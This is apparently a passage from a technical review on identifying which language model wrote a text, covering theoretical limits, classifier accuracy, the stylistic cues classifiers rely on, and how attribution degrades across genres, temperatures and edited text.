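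The variety of human writers is less of a problem for attributing text to a model than for distinguishing human text from machine text. The label "human" covers millions of people, most of whom are missing from any training set, whereas a researcher can draw as many samples as needed from one release of a model at fixed settings. Some of this difficulty returns when the label covers a whole model family, or when users give the model personas and style instructions that the researcher hasn't anticipated.

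### Impossibility results for naming the model

In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion with a different method, a framework that Gold introduced in 1967 to study language learning. An investigator sees an endless sequence of a model's outputs, in which everything the model can write eventually appears. After finitely many outputs, the investigator must settle on the right model and never change the answer, whatever order the outputs appear in.

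Attribution can fail when there are infinitely many candidate models. Suppose model k can write any string of up to k letters, all of them x, and one other model can write such strings of any length. If the longest string so far has 40 letters, the source could be model 40 or the unlimited model. The same ambiguity remains after every new output, because a longer string rules out model 40 but not the model whose limit is the new length.

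An investigator can identify the source from a finite list of models that differ in what they can write by always naming the most limited model that could have written everything seen so far. If the list held only models 3 and 5 from the example above, the answer would be model 3 until a string of four or five letters appeared. Because everything the source can write eventually appears, the answer ends up right and stays right. But most language models can be prompted to write almost anything, and differ mainly in how often they write a given text. Cebrian and colleagues prove that even two such models can be impossible to tell apart in Gold's framework. Both models in their example can write every string of x's, but the first produces strings of even length half the time and the second only a sixth of the time. Presented in order of length, the strings form the same sequence for both models.

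This proof depends on an adversary choosing the order of the outputs, which hides how often each one occurs. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples might reveal the difference, and their example lets us calculate how quickly. The distance between the two models is 1/3, so one random string allows 67% accuracy. With 50 random strings, the error rate falls below 2%. The theorem therefore applies when an attacker selects which outputs an investigator sees, and has little bearing on ordinary samples.

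Their other argument is that there are too many candidates. Starting from 359 language models and 112 datasets, they counted every possible pairing of an open model with one dataset to fine-tune it on. This gave more than 30,000 possible variants by 2025, though most of them may never have existed, and the count had been doubling about every six months.

If the candidate models are distinct, the amount of text needed to identify the right one grows slowly with the number of candidates. For K equally common models, where every pair has a per-token coefficient of 0.99, the error rate after n tokens is at most ½(K − 1) × 0.99ⁿ. This bound falls below 5% at 230 tokens for two models and at 1,255 for 30,000. Fine-tuned variants of the same model are a bigger problem because they can be nearly identical. With a coefficient of 0.9999, each of those lengths would be about a hundred times greater.

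Other formal work avoids the overlap problem by using information beyond the text. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) defines ideal attribution using a ledger of every prompt and response a provider has handled. A text counts as the provider's only if it matches an entry, so a rival model's similar style doesn't matter, but the investigator needs the provider's records. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a text derives from a particular open-weight model by looking for traces of the order in which that model saw its training data, since later examples leave stronger traces. This test can work without a list of rival models, but it requires a record of the training order.

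### When the test texts differ from the training texts

The accuracy formula assumes that the models write the same way in training and in use. For cases where they don't, Ben-David and colleagues published a bound in 2006, according to *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015). In its now usual form, a classifier h trained on texts from a source distribution S and tested on texts from a target distribution T satisfies

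e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here e_S and e_T are the error rates on the two distributions. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains the other terms. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between S and T in how often a pair of classifiers disagrees. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, e_S + e_T, that any single classifier of the same type can achieve.

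Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target texts, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

In-distribution tests measure only the first term. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled texts from the new conditions, but estimating λ requires labelled ones.

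The last term, λ, can grow when a new release writes more like a rival than like its predecessor. Suppose a classifier can only distinguish style A from style B. The old GPT always uses A, and both the old and new Claude always use B, but the new GPT uses B in 60% of its texts. If both families are equally common, the rule "A is GPT, B is Claude" makes no errors on the old releases and mislabels 30% of texts from the new ones. No other rule has a lower total error across the old and new releases, so λ is 0.3. Labeling B as GPT would correct the errors on the new GPT's B texts but mislabel every text by the old Claude.

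In general, Le Cam's lemma implies that with K equally common families, λ is at least (1 − TV) / K, where TV is the total variation distance between the new GPT's text and the old Claude's. In the example, the distance is 0.4, and the formula gives exactly 0.3. Something like this may happen in practice. Ko and colleagues' classifier attributed 32.5% of texts from later Gemini releases to Claude, though that figure doesn't measure λ, because a better classifier might have distinguished those texts from Claude's.

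A better classifier would need some other cue. If the new GPT's B texts also had unusual punctuation that the old Claude never used, a classifier that used punctuation could label both correctly, and λ would be 0. But the old releases would contain no training examples linking that punctuation to GPT. The failure would then show up in the divergence term, since the punctuation would be new.

The bound is an upper limit, and often a loose one. In the two-style example, the divergence term is also 0.3, so the bound allows an error rate of 60%, twice the actual rate. A large λ is still informative. It means that no classifier does well on both distributions, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, so adding labelled texts from the new release to the training data won't solve the problem. If the old Claude is no longer in use, the classifier's developer can drop its texts and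 train only on current releases. If people still use it, some of its texts and some of the new GPT's will remain indistinguishable to that type of classifier.

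## Accuracy on models seen in training, and the cues behind it

The easiest test for a classifier is to attribute new texts from the models it was trained on, written in response to the same kinds of prompt. Sun and colleagues gave every model in a group the same prompts so that the classifier couldn't rely on subject to tell the models apart. They collected 11,000 texts from each model, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

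The "chat" group consisted of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, queried between November 2024 and February 2025. The "instruct" group consisted of four smaller models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Both groups answered prompts from UltraChat, a collection of mostly machine-written conversations. The "base" group consisted of the same four small models before they were trained to follow instructions. Base models only continue a text, so they were given the openings of webpages from the FineWeb collection. A final test used four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5.

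| Group | Models | Chance | Accuracy | Hardest pair | Easiest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5 | 20% | 97.1% | GPT-4o and DeepSeek, 97.2% | Gemini and DeepSeek, 99.9% |
| Instruct | 4 | 25% | 96.3% | Qwen and Mistral, 96.1% | Gemma and any other, 99.9% |
| Base | 4 | 25% | 87.3% | Llama and Qwen, 81.7% | Gemma and Mistral, 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5 sizes | 4 | 25% | 59.8% | 14B and 32B, 63.1% | 14B and 72B, 85.5% |

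On the chat models, 97.1% means about 145 errors in 5,000 texts, and the sampling error is only about half a percentage point.

Five of the six pairs of base models are almost as easy to separate as their instruct versions, with accuracies between 95.7% and 98.4%. This suggests that models have distinct styles even before they learn to follow instructions. For the sixth pair, Llama and Qwen, accuracy was 97.8% for the instruct versions but 81.7% for the base models. If 81.7% is close to the best possible accuracy for that pair, the formula for groups with one similar pair limits four-way accuracy to about 91%, so this pair could account for most of the drop in the four-way score. The base models also had different prompts and sampling settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction training.

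Different sizes of Qwen2.5 were much harder to tell apart than models from different developers. Modarres and colleagues found the same with Llama. Their classifier chose correctly between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 for 61% of texts, where guessing would give 50%. It picked the correct family out of eight for 81% of texts, where guessing would give 12.5%. Models from the same developer usually share training data and methods, which seem to affect style more than the number of parameters does. Qwen2.5 7B and its base version, which have the same number of parameters, were easy to tell apart, with 96.8% accuracy.

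### Encoders, text length and training data

LLM2Vec's lead over the next-best encoder was between 4 and 7 points, depending on the group:

| Group | LLM2Vec | GPT-2 | BERT | ELMo | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.1% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Instruct | 96.3% | 92.3% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 89.8% |
| Base | 87.3% | 80.2% | 66.0% | 69.8% | 67.9% |

On the chat models, replacing BERT with LLM2Vec removed two thirds of the errors. Poor tuning of the smaller encoders probably doesn't explain this, because Sun and colleagues tried eight learning rates on them and only one on LLM2Vec. Still, ELMo, a 2018 encoder that isn't a transformer, classified more than 90% of the chat texts correctly. The chat models write differently enough from one another that the choice of encoder affects only the last few percentage points of accuracy.

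The choice of classifier matters more for text from base models, where GPT-2 was 14 points more accurate than BERT. One possible reason is that BERT's and T5's tokenisers discard line breaks and repeated spaces, while GPT-2's keeps them. Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that deleting punctuation, markdown and extra spaces lowered LLM2Vec's accuracy by 12 points on base models and only 2 on chat models.

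All these encoders were fine-tuned for attribution. Frozen embeddings do worse, and Modarres and colleagues' eight-family test helps explain why. They collected answers to 799 prompts, so each classifier had only about 640 training texts per model. Logistic regression was 66% accurate on frozen embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, compared with 80% on counts of words and short character sequences. They then averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to each prompt and subtracted that average from each answer's embedding. This removed most of what the answers shared, mainly their subject, and accuracy rose to 84%, so the original embeddings did contain the evidence, but differences in subject had obscured it. An investigator usually can't make this correction, because it requires every candidate model's answer to the same prompt.

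Longer texts are easier to attribute, as theory predicts, but most of the gain comes within the first few hundred tokens. When Sun and colleagues cut each text to its first token, the classifier still correctly attributed about half of the texts from chat and instruct models. Accuracy rose with length and began to level off at around 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words.

The first token is so informative because chat models have habitual openings. GPT-4o often starts with "Certainly", whereas Claude tends to refer back to the prompt with a phrase such as "According to the text". These openings are easy to remove, and a person who pastes an answer into an essay will probably delete "Certainly". When Modarres and colleagues cut words from the beginning and end of every text, the accuracy of their best standard classifier fell from 81% to 76%.

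The remaining cues are spread unevenly through the text. In another test, a language model paraphrased each answer, and formatting, capital letters and punctuation were then removed. Given 50 words of the edited text, the classifier was right about 22% of the time when they came from the beginning or middle and 27% when they came from the end. Given the whole text, it was right about half the time. Fifty words of edited text are therefore only a little better than guessing among the eight families.

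Accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. With only 10 training samples, the four-way classifier for instruct models was 40.3% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy stopped improving at about 10,000 samples. Collecting that many answers is practical while a model is available, but may be impossible once its developer has withdrawn it.

### Vocabulary, formatting and content

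To find out which cues the classifier used, Sun and colleagues altered the texts to remove some cues and keep others. They trained a new classifier on each altered version and tested it on texts altered in the same way.

| Text given to the classifier | Chat | Instruct | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| No punctuation, markdown or extra spaces | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
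| The same, with words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same, with letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Markdown only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% | 25% |

The 91.4% accuracy on paraphrases came from a classifier retrained on paraphrased text. It shows that paraphrased texts still contain enough evidence to identify the model most of the time, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary answers could identify the model behind a paraphrased one. An investigator who doesn't know how someone edited a text can't train on matching examples, and should expect lower accuracy.

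On chat models, classifiers reach 73.1% accuracy from markdown alone and 95.1% from the words without any markdown. These scores can't be divided into shares for each cue, because the same text often contains both kinds of evidence. Removing one cue lowers accuracy only slightly when another is sufficient, so a cue's score on its own is more informative than the small loss from removing it.

Vocabulary alone is enough to identify the model behind most texts. A classifier still got 88.9% of the chat texts right when the words were in random order, which kept it from using grammar, argument or structure. Sun and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, TF-IDF, which counts words and pairs of words and gives more weight to those that appear in few texts. Logistic regression on these weighted counts was 85.5% accurate on chat models and 83.7% on instruct models.

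Logistic regression gives each phrase a weight, so the researchers could list the phrases that most strongly indicated each model. GPT-4o's included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", while Claude's included "here", "according to" and "based on". Most were transitions or ways of adding emphasis, which a writer can use on any subject. Claude also used the very common words "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other chat models did. A text of several hundred words contains enough of these words for the difference to help identify Claude.

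Individual letters are much less useful. All the models use them at nearly the same rates, and accuracy fell to about 39% when the letters were shuffled. This is still nearly twice the 20% expected by chance with five models, possibly because shuffling doesn't change a text's length.

McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, reached a similar conclusion without a neural network. They counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech. A part-of-speech sequence records grammar but not topic, so "the old car" and "a new law" both count as "determiner, adjective, noun". They trained a gradient-boosting classifier on up to 2,000 features of each type. This kind of classifier adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

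The method's macro-F1 was 0.94 in a test with human writing, ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5, and 0.91 in one with human writing, ChatGPT and Claude. On newer data, again with human text as the third class, it reached an F1 of 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for a model from Cohere. Using more than 5,000 training texts per class didn't help. These tests are easier than Sun and colleagues' because each has only two models to tell apart, and the texts were about 300 to 500 words long. Still, they show that a classifier can identify some models from features simple enough for a person to inspect.

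Formatting is the second large cue, at least for chatbots. To isolate it, Sun and colleagues kept only headings, bold and italic text, lists and code blocks, and replaced every word with "xxx". The classifier still identified 73.1% of the chat texts. GPT-4o tends to write numbered lists in which each item starts with a bold phrase, while many of Claude's answers had no bold text or headings. Base models mostly write plain text, and the classifier's accuracy on them in this test was only 38.5%.

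A user can change the formatting with one sentence in the prompt. When Sun and colleagues asked the instruct models for plain text without lists or markdown, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words reduced it to 93.0%. The models followed these instructions, so the classifier must have relied mostly on their wording and content.

Content is harder to isolate. GPT-4o mini paraphrased the answers, translated them into Chinese or summarised them, and the classifier did about as well on the paraphrases and translations as on the word-shuffled originals. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. This is plausible, because a Chinese translation contains almost none of the original English words. But the classifier may also be using verbal habits that survive translation. If "Certainly!" always becomes the same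 Chinese phrase, that phrase can identify the model just as the English word did. Paraphrases and translations can also keep a text's layout, its length and the order of its points.

The summaries are better evidence for content because they remove most of the layout and much of the wording. Accuracy on the chat models was 58.1%, almost three times the chance level, so the models must differ to some extent in what they include. When the researchers asked a chatbot to compare pairs of answers, it described GPT-4o's as detailed explanations with background and Claude's as limited to the main points. This difference in detail could easily remain in a summary.

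Modarres and colleagues combined the two kinds of alteration. In their eight-family test, paraphrasing the whole text reduced accuracy from 81% to 72%. Cutting the beginning and end and removing formatting, capitals and punctuation reduced it to 67%, and doing both reduced it to 56%. The combined loss of 25.5 points is slightly larger than the sum of the separate losses, 23.9 points, so the two treatments seem to remove mostly different evidence. The 56% is well above the 12.5% expected from guessing but far below Sun and colleagues' 91.4% for paraphrases. Some of that difference comes from Modarres and colleagues' simpler classifier, smaller training set and longer list of candidates.

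Models may differ more in content when the prompt doesn't set a subject. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that model families favour different topics when left to choose. Within literature, for example, Llama models often wrote fantasy and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models almost never did, while Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. A classifier could use these preferences on unprompted text, but they would help little with an answer to a specific question.

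Sampling settings leave much weaker traces than the choice of model. Sun and colleagues generated texts from Llama 3.1 8B with four common methods of choosing the next token, then trained classifiers to tell the methods apart. When distinguishing two methods, the classifiers were between 50.0% and 59.6% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. When distinguishing five settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, they were 37.9% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. Sun and colleagues call this only marginally better than chance, though it is nearly double the chance rate and close to Tay and colleagues' result for Grover. The result suggests that changing the temperature wouldn't disguise a model very well. A direct test would train a classifier to tell models apart at one temperature and test it at another.

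### Can people see the difference?

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, Sun and his co-authors were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to choose between two models themselves. Their classifier was right at least 97% of the time on every pair of chat models. The human figure is informal, and the classifier had the advantage of 10,000 labelled examples from each model. But the gap fits the evidence on vocabulary, because a reader can notice "Certainly!" but is unlikely to notice that "of" appears a little less often than usual.

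Current chatbots do much better than those researchers did, without any training for the task. Desai and colleagues gave them short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs, with no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right lab for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight labs, accuracy was at most 35%. Someone who only wants to tell these three labs apart may not need a trained classifier, but labelled examples are still valuable for identifying other labs or separating two versions of one model.

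### Lasting traits or products of one prompt set

All of Sun and colleagues' chat results come from one set of prompts, UltraChat, so the classifier's accuracy may depend partly on how each model answers those questions. It does not depend on that alone, because classifiers for the instruct models kept at least 88% accuracy when the researchers trained them on one prompt set and tested them on another.

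McGovern and colleagues found signs that models in the same family share a style. The 13-, 30- and 65-billion-parameter versions of the original LLaMA used parts of speech in very similar proportions. They also trained classifiers to distinguish one model's texts from human writing, then measured the share of other machine texts that the classifiers detected. That share fell by 0.01 on texts from the same family about a new subject, but by 0.62 on texts from a different family about familiar subjects. But the sizes of Meta's OPT differed noticeably from each other, and a version of LLaMA 13B trained for chat had a different profile from the original, despite sharing its architecture.

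Results from the chat version of LLaMA suggest that a model's style comes largely from its later training, and Sun and colleagues tested this. When they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen's base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

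The cues are real properties of the models and don't depend on a particular list of questions. But they can change whenever a developer changes the training data, and two developers who train on the same chatbot's answers can produce models that write alike. Desai and colleagues suggest that such training may be why chatbots so rarely recognise the smaller labs' models.

The words typical of language models have already changed between releases. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had several models revise 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release. All the models except GPT-5 nano strongly favoured "furthermore", but words that readers once associated with ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "intricate", had largely disappeared from the newer models' revisions. A classifier that relies on a list of telltale words will therefore become less accurate as new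 models are released.

Accuracy also depends on the task. Geng and colleagues reused Sun and colleagues' code to train BERT classifiers on abstracts that language models had revised. The best accuracy was 78.6% with older models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude families, and 63.0% with newer ones. Guessing would give 25%. Both results are far below the 91.1% that BERT reached on five chat models in Sun and colleagues' test. Geng and colleagues had fewer texts, but a model also has fewer choices to make when it revises a text, because the original author has already chosen the content and most of the words. The newer models tended to stay closer to the original wording, which may be why they were harder to tell apart.

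Modarres and colleagues found the same effect within a single set of prompts. Their classifier, trained on other prompt sets, identified the right model family for 95% of arguments and advice, 88% of creative writing and 85% of explanations. It was right for only 36% of rewrites of a given text and 39% of texts that combined several sources. There were only 40 prompts of each kind, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. A classifier that does well on chatbot answers may therefore do badly on emails that people wrote and then asked a chatbot to polish, even if it was trained on text from the right model.

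Results on computer code vary even more with the test. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) collected C programs from eight models and trained CodeT5-Authorship, a classifier built on the encoder of a code model. It was 97.6% accurate at telling GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o and 95.4% accurate at telling apart five models from different developers. Comments were the strongest cue, and deleting them reduced a BERT classifier's five-way accuracy from 92.7% to 85.5%. However, the 4,000 programming tasks came from only 300 templates, so many test programs probably solved nearly the same task as a program in the training set. *AICD Bench* is much harder. It covers nine programming languages, and classifiers must sort code from 77 models into 11 model families, plus a class for human code. The best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.33. Some test programs came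 from models absent from training, but even on models seen in training, the average macro-F1 across all the classifiers was 0.15. The best classifier recognised 81% of the code from OpenAI's family, which contained just two closely related models, and 7% of the code from DeepSeek's.

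## New subjects and writing conditions, same models

A classifier trained on chatbot answers may have to attribute a patent abstract, a forum question or a news story in Hungarian. Even if it was trained on text from the same model, the new text can differ from the training data in subject, genre, language and the instructions the model received. In experiments that keep the models fixed and vary these conditions, a new subject usually reduces accuracy only slightly, while a new kind of writing can eliminate most of it.

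### New questions, same kind of answer

Sun and colleagues collected answers from their four small instruct models to four sets of prompts. Besides UltraChat, they used LmsysChat and WildChat, which contain real people's requests to chatbots, and Cosmopedia, whose prompts are meant for generating synthetic training data. They trained one classifier on each set and tested it on all four, where random guessing would be 25% accurate.

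| Test prompts | Trained on Cosmopedia | Trained on WildChat | Trained on UltraChat | Trained on LmsysChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | 99.8% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| WildChat | 94.9% | 95.7% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| UltraChat | 95.7% | 95.1% | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| LmsysChat | 88.3% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 91.8% |

Training on a different set of prompts from the test set lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.7 points, or 1.9 on average, compared with training on the same set. The choice of test prompts mattered more. Every classifier did best on Cosmopedia and worst on LmsysChat, including the one trained on LmsysChat. So if a classifier scores 90% on LmsysChat, most of its error comes from how hard those answers are to attribute, and only a small part comes from the change of prompts.

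*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) reports a narrower experiment that changed only the subject. Language models analysed political statements, always with the same instructions and in the same role. A fine-tuned T5 classifier with 220 million parameters then attributed each analysis to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large or a fifth category covering two other models. Its macro-F1 was 0.996 when the training data included other answers to the same statements, 0.991 when the test statements were missing from training, and 0.978 on a separate set of 24 new statements.

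About 440 training texts were enough to get most of the way to these scores, far fewer than the 10,000 samples at which Sun and colleagues' classifiers stopped improving. The fixed role probably helps. GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" in almost all its analyses, and a classifier can rely on such a phrase whether the statement is about taxes or immigration. The phrase would not help it identify a product review by GPT-5.2. The separate test also provides less independent evidence than its number of texts suggests, because each model answered each of the 24 statements five times at a low temperature, and those answers are likely to be similar.

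### New genres in MAABench

Ko and colleagues released MAABench in October 2026 to test larger changes. They started from human-written texts in six domains: news, Wikipedia, research abstracts, product reviews, patents and Stack Exchange questions. They gave every model only the details that accompanied each text, such as a headline, or a product's name, category and rating, and asked it to write a text to match. The models in the training data were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small and Llama 3 70B, all at a temperature of 0.7.

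The researchers asked each model for 90 to 220 words of continuous prose, with no title, list, markdown or opening remark. This removes most of the formatting and many of the habitual openings that make ordinary chatbot answers easy to attribute. If any model's text still failed a length and content check after three attempts, the researchers dropped all five texts on that subject, so every model covered the same subjects. This left about 30,000 training texts per model, and no headline or product appeared in both the training and test data.

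Ko and colleagues used the first four domains to train four encoder classifiers: DeTeCtive, OTBDetector, DA-MTL and Sun and colleagues' design, which adds a single linear layer to the encoder. All four used the same encoder, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLM2Vec. Accuracy was between 99.5% and 99.6% on new texts from the four training domains, and between 94.7% and 95.3% on patents and Stack Exchange questions. The differences between the four designs are too small to matter, since retraining a single design with another random seed changed its accuracy on the new domains by up to two points.

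When accuracy fell from 99.5% to 95%, errors rose tenfold, from one text in 200 to one in 20. The fall reflects both the new domains and the new persona instructions, which asked the model to write as a patent specialist or as a member of an online community. Unless one of these changes made attribution easier, neither can have lowered accuracy by more than the full 4.5 points.

The amount of training data affected the new domains much more than the familiar ones. With 1,000 texts per model, three of the four classifiers were already about 96% accurate on familiar domains but only 82% to 84% accurate on the new ones. With all 30,000, the gap shrank from about 13 points to 5. A developer who looked only at the in-distribution score might stop collecting data at 96%, when most of the benefit for unfamiliar genres was still to come. (OTBDetector, the exception, needed more data for everything.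 With 1,000 texts per model it was right less than half the time even on familiar domains.)

### From news to essays in OpenTuringBench

Results are much worse on OpenTuringBench, an older benchmark. La Cava and Tagarelli had seven open models, with between 4 and 11 billion parameters, write an article for each of 41,426 headlines from the news site HuffPost. They prompted the models to act as a seasoned journalist and set the temperature to 0.01, so a model almost always chose its most likely next word. To test a new domain, they had each model write roughly 1,000 essays under a different prompt.

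Ko and colleagues ran the same four classifiers on this benchmark, along with StatEnsemble, a simpler method that uses eight statistics about how predictable a text is to other language models.

| Classifier | MAABench, familiar domains | MAABench, new domains | OpenTuringBench, news | OpenTuringBench, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 99.5% | 94.7% | 99.8% | 56.6% |
| OTBDetector | 99.5% | 94.9% | 99.8% | 47.9% |
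| DA-MTL | 99.6% | 95.3% | 99.9% | 62.2% |
| Single linear layer | 99.6% | 95.0% | 89.9% | 41.1% |
| StatEnsemble | 74.4% | 58.1% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Chance | 20% | 20% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The original results for essays were similar. OTBDetector was the best of La Cava and Tagarelli's classifiers, with an accuracy of 54.8% and an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.997 on news. Their other fine-tuned classifiers had F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.46. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because the original classifiers could also label a text "human" and used smaller encoders, but in both, the best classifiers labeled roughly half to three fifths of the essays correctly.

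The gap between 41% and 62% is weak evidence about which design is better. DA-MTL normally has a second layer for detecting machine text, but Ko and colleagues switched it off for attribution. That left a linear layer trained with cross-entropy, which is also how they describe Sun and colleagues' design. As one would expect, the two were equally accurate on MAABench, but on OpenTuringBench they were 10 points apart on news and 21 points apart on essays. Either some undocumented detail differed or training on OpenTuringBench is unstable, and the paper's settings list only one random seed for it.

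StatEnsemble, which was far behind on news, was more accurate on essays than two of the encoder classifiers. Much of what the encoders had learned from news articles was evidently useless for essays. The essays still contained evidence of which model wrote them, since ATLAS, the likelihood-based method that Ko and colleagues propose, attributed 95.7% of them correctly.

### Temperature, rewriting and human text

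La Cava and Tagarelli also kept to one genre, news articles, and changed how the models produced them. Their F1 scores appear below next to the range of accuracies from Ko and colleagues' four encoder classifiers. Those accuracies are grouped, with both temperatures together and both kinds of mixed text together.

| Test texts | Original F1, OTBDetector | Accuracy in the later run |
|---|---|---|
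| Same settings as in training | 0.997 | 90–100% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.983 | 70–84% (both temperatures) |
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.838 | |
| Model rewrites its own article | 0.871 | 80–96% |
| Model revises a human article | 0.286 | 27–32% (both kinds) |
| Model continues a human article | 0.148 | |

Sun and colleagues' results suggested that changing the temperature wouldn't hide which model wrote a text, but La Cava and Tagarelli found that a large increase makes identification harder. Their OTBDetector lost just over one point when the temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.7, but 16 when it rose to 1.0. Their other fine-tuned classifiers lost between 11 and 21 points at 1.0. A model is likely to repeat the same phrases across articles at a temperature near zero, and a classifier that relies on those phrases will miss them once the wording varies. StatEnsemble lost less than two points at 1.0,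 but it had been right only 62% of the time before the increase. Including a range of temperatures in the training data would be an obvious precaution.

Rewriting reduced accuracy less than one might expect, given that it changes most of the sentences. But each model rewrote its own article, so the new wording came from the same source as the old, whereas someone trying to hide a text's origin would use a different model.

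Every classifier did poorly on texts that mixed human and machine writing. In the original test, an eighth of the texts were purely human articles, so a classifier that labeled every text "human" would have been right 12.5% of the time. On the articles that models had continued, four of the five fine-tuned classifiers were right between 14.5% and 18.7% of the time, which is hardly better. When Ko and colleagues removed the "human" label, accuracy was still about 30%, and even ATLAS reached only 42%.

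### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The same four designs, with the same encoder, lost 5 points in one benchmark and 37 to 52 in the other. The amount of training data can't explain the difference, because OpenTuringBench has about 33,000 texts per model, slightly more than MAABench.

The models in OpenTuringBench are more alike than those in MAABench, whose five models come from five developers. All seven are small, and one, NeuralChat, is based on another, Mistral 7B. This pair can't account for most of the loss, though, because a classifier that recognised the other five models and guessed between these two would still be right 86% of the time. Four of the seven are also the models that Sun and colleagues' classifiers recognised across prompt sets with an average loss of two points. ATLAS could not have been right 95.7% of the time if the models wrote indistinguishable essays.

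A more likely cause is that the training texts in OpenTuringBench all belong to one genre and follow one prompt. If Llama has its own way of quoting an invented official and Gemma has its own way of closing a news story, these habits identify the models throughout training, and nothing in training discourages a classifier from relying on them. The quoting habit would be less useful for essays, which rarely quote officials. MAABench's classifiers had to recognise GPT-5 in encyclopedia entries, abstracts and reviews as well as news, so habits that appear only in news could help with at most a quarter of their training data. UltraChat is also a single prompt set, but its requests are varied, which may be why Sun and colleagues' classifiers transferred well from it.

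Text length could be one such shortcut. The OpenTuringBench prompt gave no word limit, and the models wrote articles of different lengths. In the training data, Gemma's articles average 342 words (standard deviation 53) and NeuralChat's average 585 (standard deviation 97). If the lengths are normally distributed, a cutoff at about 427 words would separate these two models correctly 95% of the time from length alone. The models may not keep these lengths when they write essays. Length is less useful as a shortcut in MAABench, because the averages for its five model families range only from 162 to 199 words and the same length limits apply in the new domains.

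The prompts probably also matter because OpenTuringBench's news prompt didn't rule out headlines, bylines or markdown, so a classifier could learn how each model lays out an article. MAABench's models had to write plain prose in both training and test. The near-zero temperature also made each model's training articles more uniform than they would be in ordinary use.

These differences would all affect accuracy in the same direction, and the published results can't show how much each contributes. Training on MAABench's news articles alone and testing on its patents would isolate the effect of having several genres in the training data. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that a classifier can reach about 95% accuracy on an unfamiliar genre when its training data are varied and the test texts follow similar rules of length and format. A classifier trained on one genre with one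 prompt may be wrong half the time on another genre, and this can't be predicted from its score on the genre it was trained on.

### Academic disciplines

Results for academic writing fall between these. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, collected human-written texts in the sciences, humanities and social sciences from Wikipedia, preprints and published books. They asked five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, to act as an editor and polish each text. Human writing was a sixth label, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

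A fine-tuned RoBERTa had F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.88 when trained and tested on the same discipline, and between 0.67 and 0.83 when tested on a different one. The average fell from 0.84 to 0.76. The lowest score was for transfer between the sciences and the humanities, which probably differ in more than subject, since a physics preprint and a history book are different kinds of writing. F1 fell much less between the sciences and the social sciences, and in one direction it hardly fell at all.

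Results on polished texts also help explain the failure on revised news articles in OpenTuringBench. In Liu and colleagues' data, the models revised text that someone else had written, and a classifier trained on such texts identified the model most of the time. Geng and colleagues' classifiers, trained on revised abstracts, also did far better than chance. So a model leaves evidence of its identity when it revises human writing, but a classifier trained only on articles written from scratch has not learned to find it. For polished emails or essays, it would make sense to train on polished texts.

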